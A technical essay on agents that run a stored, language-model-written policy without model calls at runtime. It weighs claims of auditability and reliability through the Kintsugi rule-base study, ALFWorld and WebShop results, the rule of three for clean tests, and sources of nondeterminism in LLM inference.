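# Running a learned policy without language-model calls: auditability, reliability and what is lost

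## What it means to run a learned policy without a language model

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal in several steps. At each step, it takes in information about its surroundings, picks an action and continues from the result. The rule that determines which action it takes in each situation is its *policy*. A policy can take any form, such as a lookup table, a list of if-then statements, a computer program or the weights of a neural network. Agents today usually use a large language model as their policy and call it at every step. Some developers instead use a language model to work out how to do a task, store the result as rules, tables or code, and have an ordinary program run it without the model. They claim that such a system is easier to audit and more reliable than the usual agent. This combines several claims, and some can be true while others are false.

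### The agent loop

The usual agent follows a loop that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) put into its standard form. At step t the agent receives an observation o_t, such as a web page or a customer's message. It then takes an action a_t according to a policy π(a_t | c_t), where the context c_t is the whole history (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t). The policy is a probability distribution, and the bar means "given". The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of the history, and the program samples one. *ReAct* also lets the model write "thoughts", text that changes nothing in the outside world but is added to the context and so affects the next action.

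The loop was attractive because it required no task-specific training. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, it beat methods trained on thousands of task instances by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and by 10 on WebShop, a simulated online store. The design is now so common that Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

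The same feature makes the loop hard to predict. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent's future actions are undetermined until the observations come in. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* recommends such agents for open-ended problems whose steps can't be planned in advance, and warns of higher costs and compounding errors.

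### A stored policy and the program that runs it

The alternative is to use the language model only before deployment. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) does this to find personal details in court decisions. A language model wrote and revised text-matching patterns in fewer than 20 calls, over about 12 minutes. After that, only the patterns ran, taking 0.6 milliseconds per document, compared with roughly 1,500 for asking the model directly. Speed alone can make this approach necessary. A humanoid robot needs commands faster than a language model can be queried, so *HuGo* (Choi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) has the model write code that reads the robot's situation at every timestep and issues the next command.

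Such a system stores the policy in a frozen form, called the *policy artifact*. A *state reader* turns messages, pages or sensor data into the *state*, which is the set of facts about the current situation that the system can read and base decisions on. The *controller* is an ordinary program that takes the state, applies the artifact and issues the action. *Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) writes the action without a probability distribution, as a_t = E(K, s_t, g), where E is the controller, K the artifact, s_t the state and g the goal.

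A small invented example shows the parts at work. An online shop runs a refund desk. It could tell a language model to "check eligibility for a refund", an instruction that Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint First, Model Second*, use to illustrate how loosely a model can read a prompt. Instead the shop has three rules. The controller tries them in order and stops at the first that fits:

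1. If the item is faulty and arrived at most 90 days ago, refund the price.
2. If the item arrived more than 30 days ago, refuse.
3. If the item is unopened, refund the price.

The state holds three facts: days since delivery, whether the item is faulty, whether the buyer has opened it.

A customer reports a kettle with a cracked lid, delivered 45 days ago and already opened. Rule 1 applies, so the controller issues a refund. It also writes a *trace*, a record of which entries in the artifact produced the action. Here, the trace records that rule 1 applied because faulty = yes and days = 45. The order of the rules is part of the policy, since the controller would refuse the same customer a refund if rule 2 came first.

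Another customer wants to return headphones that arrived ten days ago. The box is open and the headphones work, but the customer dislikes the sound. Rule 1 doesn't apply because the headphones aren't faulty, rule 2 because they arrived too recently, and rule 3 because the box is open. When no rule applies, the policy uses the *fallback*, the action its designers chose for such cases. Here the fallback sends the request to a clerk, but it could instead refuse the request or send it to a language model.

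The customer who dropped the kettle is a harder case because the state has no field for who caused the damage. Rule 1 matches, the shop pays, and the trace looks as clean as before. *Coverage* is the share of situations met in deployment for which the artifact specifies an appropriate action. This request falls outside it, but the fallback doesn't run because a rule matched. A shop that estimates its coverage by counting unmatched requests will miss every case of this kind.

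### Four degrees of removal

Developers use words like "deterministic" and "compiled" for systems that differ considerably in how much of the language model remains at runtime.

In the strictest case, the policy runs without any language model. RuleChef in its basic form and Kintsugi both work this way. The refund desk would too if customers ticked a "faulty" box on a form and the delivery date came from the order database.

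Most customers write sentences, though, and someone or something has to turn "the lid was cracked when I unpacked it" into faulty = yes. Many designs allow *bounded model calls* for this, each limited to one narrow subtask, with a trigger and an output format that the developers fix in advance. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses them to extract fields from badly scanned invoices. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to couple models with rules, calls the arrangement "Model as Sensor" and adds a check. The model must support each statement with a word-for-word quote, a program tests whether the quote occurs in the document, and a rule then accepts or rejects the statement. The check still accepts a plausible wrong value if the quote is genuine. With a small open model, the strict quote rule also rejected correct values, which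 made extraction worse than with the model alone (45% against 60%).

*Zero-LLM execution* means that the system calls no language model to choose an action, so a desk that uses one only to fill in the state still counts. The label can make such a desk sound more reliable than it is, because if the model misreads "cracked", the wrong rule fires even though the controller is working correctly.

Qiu and colleagues also use bounded calls, inside a program that human experts supply. On TravelPlanner, a test of trip planning under constraints, their system produced acceptable plans 35.56% of the time, compared with 18.00% for the best earlier system on the same model, and broke constraints 11 times, compared with 275. Almost two thirds of its plans still failed. Because experts supplied the procedure, the result is evidence for putting the path into code, but it doesn't show whether a model can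 learn a good path.

Another design keeps the whole model as a fallback. The controller handles what the artifact covers and the model handles the rest, as in *Bellman Language Models* (2026), where the model answers a customer's off-script questions but is not used for routine turns. El Yadouni and Li (2026), in *TraceCompiler*, build fixed workflows from recordings of an agent's past runs. A router sends a request to a workflow if the two are similar enough, and otherwise to the general agent. Sending an unfamiliar request to a workflow may carry out the wrong procedure, whereas sending a familiar one to the agent only takes one ordinary agent run. El Yadouni and Li therefore set a cautious threshold, but they did not measure how often the router is right, and one of their workflows ends by requesting money. With a model as fallback, any guarantee about the controller applies only to the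 requests that reach it. At the refund desk, a model would again decide the case of the opened headphones, and disputed returns are probably where a shop most wants consistency.

Finally, a model can write a new program for each task and take no part in running it. Baya, a web agent built by Chow and colleagues, writes its program before it opens any page of the live site. If the shop's owner asks for refunds to everyone who bought a recalled kettle, the model writes a short loop over the order database and an ordinary interpreter executes it. Nothing the program reads while running can add a step to it. But because each program is new, no earlier request has tested it, and it may run without anyone having read it. Much of the case for a stored policy depends on reuse, and that part does not apply to a program written for a single task.

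### Older systems of the same kind

Programs acted on stored rules or precomputed policies long before language models existed. Expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, which a general program called an inference engine applied. The best-known commercial example is XCON, which configured computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation. Dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman set out in a 1957 book, computes a policy by working backwards from the end of a task to find the best action in each state. The result can be a table in which a controller simply looks up each action. Rule-based dialogue managers ran telephone booking lines by tracking which details the caller had given and asking for the next missing one. More recently, LLM+P (2023) used a language model to translate a problem into a formal planning language and left the planning to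 a classical solver. Code as Policies, which Choi and colleagues name as their forerunner, had a language model write robot programs using existing perception and control routines.

The main change is in who writes the rules. Kovács and colleagues argue that the main problem with rule systems was always the labour of writing and maintaining them by hand, rather than their accuracy. A language model removes much of that labour. Handschuh and colleagues see checking drafts as the new bottleneck, now that they are easy to produce.

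### The claim in seven premises

The claim that these systems are easier to audit and more reliable needs at least the following.

1. **The competence can be stored in the artifact.** A 30-day limit fits into a rule without trouble. Whether any number of rules could hold a good clerk's sense that a story does not add up is much less clear.
2. **The same state gives the same action.** This concerns the controller. It does not promise that the same message always yields the same state.
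3. **A person can trace each action to entries in the artifact and examine them.** With three rules that is easy. With several thousand that interact, a trace may be complete and still tell the reader little.
4. **The controller chooses at least as well as the model would.** The comparison is with the best model available at the time, so the bar rises with every release.
5. **Deployment stays within coverage.** Otherwise much depends on the fallback, and on whether the system notices that it needs one.
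6. **Attackers gain fewer openings.** The main worry is *prompt injection*: text planted in data that a language model reads, meant to make the model follow the planter's instructions. No message can argue rule 2 away, though a customer can still lie about a fault.
7. **Whatever entered the artifact deserved to.** Some process accepted each rule before deployment, and the rest of the argument inherits its mistakes.

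Auditability depends mostly on premises 2 and 3, and reliability on premises 1, 4 and 5. Suppose a typing error had changed the 30 days in rule 2 to 13. The desk would refuse the same customers every time and leave a complete trace of each refusal. Premises 2 and 3 would hold in full, but the shop would repeat its mistake more consistently than any language model would. Premise 2 seems the easiest to meet, since ordinary software mostly provides it. Premises 5 and 7 look the hardest, because both involve situations that nobody has seen yet.

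### What a test without failures can show

Evidence for those two premises often takes the form of a clean test: the system handled n cases and got none wrong. A simple piece of statistics, the *rule of three*, says how much that is worth. Suppose each case fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in n cases is then (1−p)^n. As p grows, a clean test becomes less and less likely, and the usual 95% limit is the value of p at which its chance has dropped to 5%:

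(1−p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1−p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00. For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presents this formula, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no complications.

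If the refund desk passes 100 test requests without an error, its failure rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, or 300 wrong decisions a month at 10,000 requests. To support a rate below one in a thousand, the shop needs about 3,000 test cases without an error. Handschuh and colleagues report five runs in which a model drafted a rule from a policy sentence, and every run ended with a rule that passed all six hidden cases. Even if those cases had been drawn at random from real use, a rule that passed all six could still be wrong about 39% of the time. This figure comes from the exact calculation, because the 3/n approximation used for the larger tests is too rough for n = 6.

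Independence between trials also matters more here than it does in surgery. A controller that always gives the same action in the same state will pass a test every time if it passes once, so a thousand repetitions of one request count as one trial. The cases have to be different situations, sampled the way they will occur in deployment. They also have to be cases that were not used to revise the rules. In two of those five runs, the first draft failed and the model repaired it using the checker's message. Once a system has revised its rules until a set of cases passes, that result is partly due to the revision, and 3/n no longer bounds the failure rate.

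## How policy knowledge is learned, accepted and then executed

The claim depends on its first premise, that a policy artifact can hold the competence a task requires. Cao and colleagues tested this premise in detail with Kintsugi, which they published in May 2026. Between runs, a language model, the *editor*, proposes changes to improve a rule base. An ordinary program then acts on the result, and the editor never acts in deployment. Each change must pass a set of checks, the *acceptance gate*, before it enters the artifact. The gate measures each change on *test banks*, which are fixed sets of tasks.

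Most of the evidence comes from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The game describes a room, and the player types commands such as "go to microwave 1" or "open cabinet 1". At every step the game lists the commands it will accept. A typical task is to heat a cup and put it into a cabinet within 50 steps. There are six kinds of task: put one object somewhere, put two objects somewhere, look at an object under a lamp, and clean, heat or cool an object before putting it away. The standard test has 134 games in rooms that do not appear in the training games.

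### The layers of the rule base

Kintsugi stores its artifact as a structured text file with eight layers. The layers rest on a declared source of information, which in ALFWorld is the game's text and list of accepted commands.

| Layer | What it holds | Example from heating a cup |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Ways to turn raw input into objects and relations | The player is at cabinet 1 and holds cup 2 |
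| Predicates | Yes-or-no tests on those facts | Is the container here closed, and does it open? |
| Object facts | Types of object, their uses and usual places | A microwave heats things |
| Operators | What an action requires and what it changes | Putting a cup into a cabinet requires an open door |
| Policy rules | Which action to take under which conditions | Open the goal cabinet before putting the cup in |
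| Monitors and recovery | Signs of failure and responses to them | React when the game refuses a command |
| Experience | Past edits, accepted or rejected, with their evidence | The failed run behind a rule |
| Goals | The stages of each kind of task | Find, take, heat, carry, put away |

The layers help the editor find the cause of a failure. If the player never found the cup, the fault probably lies in the grounding or in the facts about where cups usually are. If the player held the cup but never heated it, the editor should look at the facts about tools or the link between a rule and its command.

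### From a failed run to an accepted rule

In one early failure, the controller found the right object, picked it up and carried it to the goal. The container there was closed and none of the controller's rules called for opening it, so it lost the game.

The editor receives a shortened record of such runs, with the rules that fired and the game's responses. It may write to only two files, the rule base and its own notes, and may run only one command, the one that tests the artifact. This stops it from solving the game with improvised code that never enters the rule base. What it produces is a *typed edit*, a record with seven fields:

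Δ = (layer, key, operation, payload, evidence, metric, regression set)

The layer and key specify where the change goes. The operation is chosen from a fixed list that includes "add a rule" and "change a threshold", and the payload is the new content. The last three fields record the failed runs that prompted the edit, the measure it should improve and the tasks on which performance must not drop.

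For the closed container, the operation is "add a rule" and the payload is a rule called OpenGoalRecep, short for "open the goal receptacle". Its action is OPEN, and it has four conditions: the task ends with putting an object somewhere, the held object is ready to be placed, the player is at the goal, and the container there is closed but can open.

A program called the applier checks the edit's form before the edit is used in a game. It rejects the edit if the operation doesn't belong to that layer, the place in the file doesn't exist, a field is missing, or the rule refers to a predicate or skill that the system doesn't have. If a predicate is misspelled, for example, the edit fails and the editor gets the error message back. The applier doesn't check whether a rule makes sense for household tasks, so it would accept a well-formed rule that opens every cabinet in the house.

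After a few trial games to confirm that the new artifact runs at all, the gate compares it with the old one on two test banks. The target bank T contains the kind of task that the edit should repair. The protected bank P contains tasks that already worked. Write K for the old artifact, K′ for the new one, and M_B(K) for the share of bank B that K solves. H_T(K) is a health measure that the developers declare beforehand, scored so that higher is better, such as how rarely the game refuses a command. The symbol ⊥ stands for an edit that the applier rejected. The gate accepts K′ exactly when

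K′ ≠ ⊥ and M_P(K′) ≥ M_P(K), and

either M_T(K′) > M_T(K), or M_T(K′) = M_T(K) and H_T(K′) > H_T(K).

An edit must not make the protected tasks worse, and it must either improve the target tasks or hold them steady while improving the health measure. The health measure allows for repairs that take several edits. For example, a rule that gets the player to the microwave adds no wins until another rule heats the cup.

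For OpenGoalRecep, the target bank contains games that end at a closed container. The protected bank contains games with open containers and with surfaces that have no door. Suppose the old artifact wins none of ten target games and all 30 protected games (these numbers are invented). If the new artifact wins all 40, the gate accepts it. Cao and colleagues also describe a tempting alternative, a rule that always opens containers. The protected bank is meant to catch rules like this, which help with closed cabinets but elsewhere make the agent waste steps or try to open things that don't open.

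### One decision of the controller

Suppose the controller has found cup 2, heated it and carried it to cabinet 1, which is closed. The controller sorts the policy rules by priority number, tests their conditions in order and stops at the first rule that fits, which here is OpenGoalRecep. That rule's action, OPEN, is abstract, so a fixed table of skills turns it into the command "open cabinet 1".

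The game replies that the cabinet is open. The state changes, OpenGoalRecep no longer fits, and the next match is a rule called DepositHeld, which puts the cup inside. The trace of the whole game is a chain of rule names:

SearchUnvisited → GrabTarget → GoToProcessTool → ProcessHere → TransportToGoal → OpenGoalRecep → DepositHeld

The order of the rules matters here too. If DepositHeld ranked above OpenGoalRecep and didn't check for a closed door itself, the controller would keep trying to put the cup in a closed cabinet.

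### What the gate guarantees

Cao and colleagues prove three propositions about this procedure:

1. If an artifact is well formed and the applier accepts an edit, the new artifact is well formed too.
2. An accepted edit never lowers the success rate on its protected bank.
3. A rejected edit leaves the deployed artifact unchanged.

Each proof is a few lines long because each proposition restates something that the applier or the gate does by construction. Cao and colleagues call the results intentionally narrow. They cover only the situations in finite test banks.

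Even within a single bank, the second proposition does not guarantee that every protected win is kept, because M is an average. If the old artifact wins 30 of 41 protected games, a new one could lose five of those, win five that the old one lost, and still pass. An unchanged average means that no win was lost only if the old artifact won every game in the bank. The protected bank can also change between edits, so a later edit may break something that an earlier bank covered.

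The proof also assumes that the same artifact always gets the same score on the same bank. *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) shows what can happen when scores vary. It improves the software around a language model, such as its prompts and tools, and also puts each edit through a gate. With GPT-5.4 on GAIA, a test of multi-step information retrieval, success never rose above its initial 73.8% and ended at 49.5%. Each edit did too little damage for the gate to detect against the noise in the model's behaviour. Kintsugi avoids this problem in a text game, where a fixed program repeats its moves. On a live website or a physical robot, the proposition would hold only for the measured scores.

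### Results in three text environments

Kintsugi, with gpt-5.5 as the editor, started with no policy rules and won none of the 134 ALFWorld games. The first round of editing added eight rules for finding, taking and putting down objects, which raised the total to 41 wins. Two rules for using a lamp raised it to 59, and three more for cleaning, heating and cooling raised it to 134. In each round, the controller went from winning none of the target games to winning all of them, and it lost none of the games it had won before.

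Thirteen rules are enough because the games repeat a few patterns. Cleaning a plate and heating a potato are the same procedure with a different tool, so three rules covered 75 games.

TextCraft is a game in which the player has at most 40 actions to collect materials and combine them according to recipes. Kintsugi solved all 100 test items. Its policy works backwards from the requested item, checks which ingredients are missing and makes those first. Language models tended to craft too early or forget an intermediate product.

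WebShop went less well, with 52% success over 100 sessions. The player gets a shopper's request, searches a simulated store, compares products, chooses options and buys one within 15 steps. A session counts as a success only if the purchase earns at least 0.99 of a maximum reward of 1. The rules track hard limits such as price and block purchases that break them. But the visible product text may omit the attribute that matters most, and the search may rank the right product below similar but wrong ones. Some new rules fixed a visible case without reliably raising the reward. The artifact holds only part of the competence here, because it is hard to write a rule that judges which of several imperfect matches a shopper would want.

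### The test games also shaped the rules

The 134 ALFWorld games are supposed to be a final test on unseen rooms. Cao and colleagues fully audit one construction run, which used the older model gpt-4o as the editor. In that run, the gate check played all 134 games at the start and again after each of ten edits, for a total of 1,474 games. Because the editor diagnoses failures from sampled records of these checks, it learned from the same games that produced the final score.

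The headline artifact, which gpt-5.5 built, has no equally complete audit, but the sizes of its target groups suggest the same practice. The three groups contained 41, 18 and 75 games, 134 in total. *EVOKE* (2026), another project that uses the benchmark, lists the games in the unseen test set: 24 with one object and 17 with two (41 together), 18 with a lamp, and 31 of cleaning, 23 of heating and 21 of cooling (75 together). The target groups were therefore the test set, divided by type of task. The artifact was frozen before its final evaluation, as Cao and colleagues state, but by then it had almost certainly been fitted to the games in that evaluation.

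According to *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025), ALFWorld has 3,553 training games and another 140 test games set in rooms seen in training. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes a loop for repairing programs that operate a computer. The loop uses language models to judge the draft programs and uses the benchmark's reward only to measure the finished program.

The 100% score is still good evidence for the first premise, which requires only that some artifact can hold the competence. This one wins every game, and its thirteen general rules are too few to store 134 room layouts. The interface also did not reveal where the objects were. The score is much weaker evidence that the policy covers new situations. If the 134 games had been untouched, the rule of three would limit the failure rate to about 2.2%, but these games guided the editing, and the five repeated runs add no new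 ones. Cao and colleagues describe the score as "closure on their declared evaluation banks". Fresh ALFWorld games would probably give a similar result, because they follow the same six patterns. Running the policy on the 140 games in familiar rooms would have been an easy way to check.

Their experiments on MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot tasks, come closer to properly separating training and test data. The success rate was 98.6% on the training runs and 98.3% on 2,500 runs from held-out starting positions. Both sets of runs used the same 50 tasks, so the results don't measure performance on new tasks.

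### How much the controller already knew

Although the editor started with a score of 0 out of 134, it already had a lot to work with. The developers supplied the translation from game text to facts, as well as ready-made skills, including one for going to whichever tool a process requires. The editor could also read the source code for the predicates and the rule engine. Cao and colleagues compare this to giving a robot its manual, which seems fair, but with that much help, the starting score reflects missing rules more than missing knowledge.

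The audited gpt-4o run shows this more clearly. Without a description of the high-level plans that the controller could use, gpt-4o kept proposing rules that were malformed or too narrow and never produced a working artifact. With that description, it proposed ten edits, and the gate accepted all ten. The first nine won no games but passed because each closed a gap that the gate's checks had listed. The tenth raised the score from 0 to 134. This jump suggests that the controller's code could already play from a complete set of plans and lacked only the last one. Someone who read only the artifact would therefore miss a good part of how the system wins.

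Cao and colleagues also disabled one layer at a time in the finished ALFWorld artifact and ran 120 games each time. The controller won no games without grounding, predicates, object facts or policy rules, and 40 without goals. It still won all 120 without the recovery layer or without the operators, which describe what each action requires and changes. Removing either of these two layers caused failures only in separate probes. The recovery probe was a single test case, and in the operator probe the researchers queried action effects that they had deleted. They did not test removing the experience layer, which is a record of past edits. Cao and colleagues call their layers "load-bearing", but the tests support this for only five of the eight in ordinary ALFWorld play.

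A smaller test of 48 games tested the object facts in separate groups. The controller won 23 games without the facts about which things open and what tools do, and all 48 without the facts about where objects usually are. Searching in a poor order apparently does little harm when the limit is 50 steps.

### The same knowledge in a model's hands

A different experiment kept the ALFWorld knowledge fixed, varied how it was applied, and averaged the results over five runs. gpt-4o won 39.5% of the games on its own, 50% with the whole rule base in its prompt, and 97.8% when it could instead look up individual facts and rules with tools. The controller, running the rule base directly, won 100%.

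Of the 23 heating games, gpt-4o won five without the rule base, eight with it in the prompt and 21 with lookup tools, while the controller won all 23. With the rule base in the prompt, gpt-4o typically chose commands that the game accepted but at the wrong moment, such as searching one container when a rule already pointed to another.

Cao and colleagues' results point to their conclusion that the knowledge works best when a program executes it, though removing the model altogether added only about two percentage points. The largest gain, almost 48 points, came earlier, when the model got its knowledge through lookups instead of one long prompt. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar effect. Jev, a model for choosing among actions, won 42 of the 134 games by itself and 116 when a program showed it what each command would lead to and which new commands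 would become available.

The results in the other two environments are mixed. On TextCraft, gpt-4o with lookup tools reached 97%, close to the controller's 100%. On WebShop, the model did better with the rules in its prompt than with tools, probably because comparing products is easier when everything is in context at once.

The experiment also had an older model, the November 2024 version of gpt-4o, read a rule base written by gpt-5.5. If gpt-5.5 had read its own rules from the prompt, it might have followed them far better. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the gap at 50% comes from using a model at all and how much from using an old one.

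### What other models score

For gpt-4o, 39.5% is a surprisingly low score. Jung and Jung (2026), in *SGG-ReflAct*, also ran gpt-4o on the standard 134-game set. It won 78.4% of games when it chose each action without writing any thoughts, and 80.6% with the ReAct loop. With their method, the model writes four sub-goals at the start and compares its situation with the current sub-goal before each action. This raised its score to 90.3% without any learned rule base. Kintsugi won 13 more games than gpt-4o did with this method, whereas the original comparison implied a lead of about 80.

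The other agents' scores in Kintsugi's main comparison don't settle the question either. Cao and colleagues copied them from earlier papers, so the models and prompts differ from row to row.

Newer models do well once someone has tuned the software around them. *HarnessX* covers three models on the 134 games, before and after this tuning. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a small model with seven billion parameters.

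| Player | ALFWorld success | Source |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o without the rule base | 39.5% | Cao and colleagues |
| gpt-4o with sub-goals | 90.3% | Jung and Jung |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, before and after tuning | 83.6%, 94.8% | *HarnessX* |
| GPT-5.4, before and after tuning | 76.9%, 97.8% | *HarnessX* |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before and after tuning | 53.0%, 97.0% | *HarnessX* |
| Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning | 96.1% | *Depth Before Breadth* |
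| Kintsugi's controller | 100% | Cao and colleagues |

*HarnessX* measures success generously. It counts a game as won if either of two attempts succeeds, reports the best round as its tuned figure, and uses the same games for tuning and final scoring. Kintsugi also tunes and scores on the same games, so the two are comparable in that respect. The difference between 97.8% and 100% is three games.

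The set-up can matter more than the model. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), the same Qwen3.5-9B reached only 24.6% with plain ReAct and five attempts per game. A larger open model, Qwen3-235B, went from 61% with ReAct to 97% with a graph-based planning method, according to *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026). GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are no longer the newest models, and their successors would presumably need less help. On ALFWorld, then, the stored policy does only slightly better than a model agent with a good set-up, and its main advantage is that it runs without model calls.

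The models' mistakes help explain why rules do so well here. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) tested six models as players, and most of them did far worse when an object needed cleaning, heating or cooling first. One won 88.9% of the lamp games but 8.7% of the heating games. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, Gemma-4-26B with ReAct won 95.8% of the simplest games and none of the cleaning, heating or cooling ones. These tasks require a few steps in a fixed order, which a rule base can easily store.

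The ranking reverses on WebShop. After tuning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 76% and GPT-5.4 reached 73% in *HarnessX*, again with two attempts. *Depth Before Breadth* reports 80.2% for a trained model with only 1.5 billion parameters. These experiments used different sessions, so the margins over Kintsugi's 52% are rough, but they are large. A small neural network evidently captures more of the skill needed for this kind of shopping than the rule base does.

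### When nobody supplies the state or the movements

In ALFWorld, the agent reads in text that a cabinet is closed. A robot has to detect this from a camera image and then move its arm to open the door. Kintsugi learns neither skill. Its robot experiments take exact object positions from a simulator and use existing movement routines.

The limits appear in RoboSuite, a simulator for robot arms. Over 15 tasks with five starting positions each, Kintsugi succeeded in 68 of 75 runs. It completed 12 of the tasks every time and failed once each at opening a door and at assembling nuts. It failed all five runs of tool_hang, in which the robot must insert a frame into a stand and hang a tool on it. Some edits brought the frame closer to the right place, but it never ended up between the walls of the stand, so the gate rejected them. The rules had the steps in the right order, but they could only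 call movements the robot already had, and none of those kept the frame in contact with the stand while turning it.

The results were even worse in a test with a simulated kitchen cabinet. A single rule had been enough to open a cabinet in ALFWorld, but here, after 38 attempted edits, the robot opened the door in at most two of 20 runs because its motor controller could not produce the necessary motion.

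Language models face the same obstacle when they do this work themselves. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that process both images and text. GPT-6 Astra scored highest on planning tasks, at 80.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on tasks that required controlling a robot arm or gripper, at 47.8%. Only eight of the 157 planning tasks were solved by all ten models, and seven of those came from VirtualHome, a household simulator that gives the model the state as symbols instead of images.

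## Determinism and reproducibility

Kintsugi's controller repeats its moves in a fixed game, and the second premise makes this a general claim: the same state gives the same action. Developers who call a system "deterministic" or "reproducible" may mean this, but they may also mean something else. The refund desk helps to keep four properties apart:

- *Repeatability*: the same input gives the same output. Two identical requests about a cracked kettle, sent on the same day, get the same decision.
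- *Replay*: someone can reproduce a past run exactly. A year later, an auditor can go through the kettle request again and see every step.
- *Stability*: behaviour stays the same over months. The desk decides in December as it did in March, unless the shop has changed a rule.
- *Smoothness*: similar inputs get similar outputs.

The premise covers only repeatability, and a system can have that without the other properties. The desk always refunds an unopened toaster 30 days after delivery and always refuses it after 31, so it is repeatable but not smooth. The shop wanted that sharp limit, and anyone can find it in rule 2. A language model's abrupt changes in output are harder to find, and making the model repeatable doesn't remove them. A repeatable model that treats "the lid was cracked" and "there was a crack in the lid" differently will do so every time.

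### Why a model varies at temperature zero

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each possible next token i it computes a score z_i, called a logit. The program around it then picks a token with probability

P(i) = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

where T is the *temperature*. As T approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest logit, so at temperature zero the program simply takes that token. At higher temperatures a *seed*, a fixed starting number for the random generator, makes the draws repeatable. But as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed deals only with the random draws. The logits themselves can vary too.

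The logits vary because computers store floating-point numbers with a limited number of digits and round the rest, so the order of additions can change the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first addition, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Each logit is the result of a huge number of such sums.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) showed that the answer a user gets from a language-model server depends on how busy the server is. The server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*, and its software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. If the server receives exactly the same set of requests, it returns exactly the same results. The common explanation for varying answers, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, is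 therefore mostly wrong.

Outputs can also vary without batching. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) got different texts from a model that handled one request at a time, until they switched off one of the graphics processor's standard routines. In one comparison, a logit at step 280 was 24.5 instead of 24.625. This reversed the order of the top two tokens, and the texts differed from there on because each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

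### How much models vary

Thinking Machines Lab prompted a large open model, Qwen3-235B, with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Both answers are correct, so counting distinct texts is a strict test. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends requiring identical text only where the product or an audit needs it, and otherwise comparing how well the task was done. For an agent, it matters most whether the action is the same. Qi and colleagues tested this with 188 requests that a model had to answer by calling a program function. Changing the other requests in the batch altered the call in two cases, so about 99% of the calls stayed the same. In their wider tests, which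 compared complete texts, only 52.59% of pairs matched.

A 1% chance of a change matters more in a long run. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, and each step repeats with probability 0.99 as long as all earlier steps did. The chance that the whole run repeats is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

Nearly one run in five would take a different path at some step. For the whole run to repeat with probability 0.99, each step would need to repeat with probability of about 0.9995. This calculation covers only the path, and two different paths can still end in the same refund.

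Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how randomness affects outcomes by having agents try to repair 500 software bugs ten times in each of 12 set-ups. The share of bugs repaired differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst runs of the same set-up. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this variation, and it cut one agent's average success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

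Other averages vary less between runs. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, three complete reruns had a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. But an agent can keep the same success rate while failing different people each time, so a steady average is less reassuring to the shop's customers than to the shop.

How repeatable an agent looks also depends on whether one compares its decisions or its tool calls. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 each of 50 invented data problems three times. All three decisions agreed in 84% of cases, but the agent used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. For one trade with a negative price, the agent decided to quarantine the record in all three runs but called the tool for alerting a person in only one. The runs used the provider's default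 temperature, so they include random sampling. The 84% may be too high, because the software filled in a standard decision whenever it could not find one in the model's answer.

Hosted models differ widely in how consistently they answer the same prompt. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, sent the same prompts repeatedly to nine models at temperature zero and compared the answers character by character. The average match ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. The low scores exaggerate the difference in content, since one extra word near the start shifts every later character.

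### Silent updates and retirements

A provider can also change the model, or the hardware and software that run it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. They compared the probabilities each service reported for the first token of its reply and found 37 likely changes on 29 services. The method can't distinguish a change to the model from a change of hardware. Thirty-four of the 37 involved models whose weights anyone can download, so choosing an open model does not ensure stability if somebody else hosts it.

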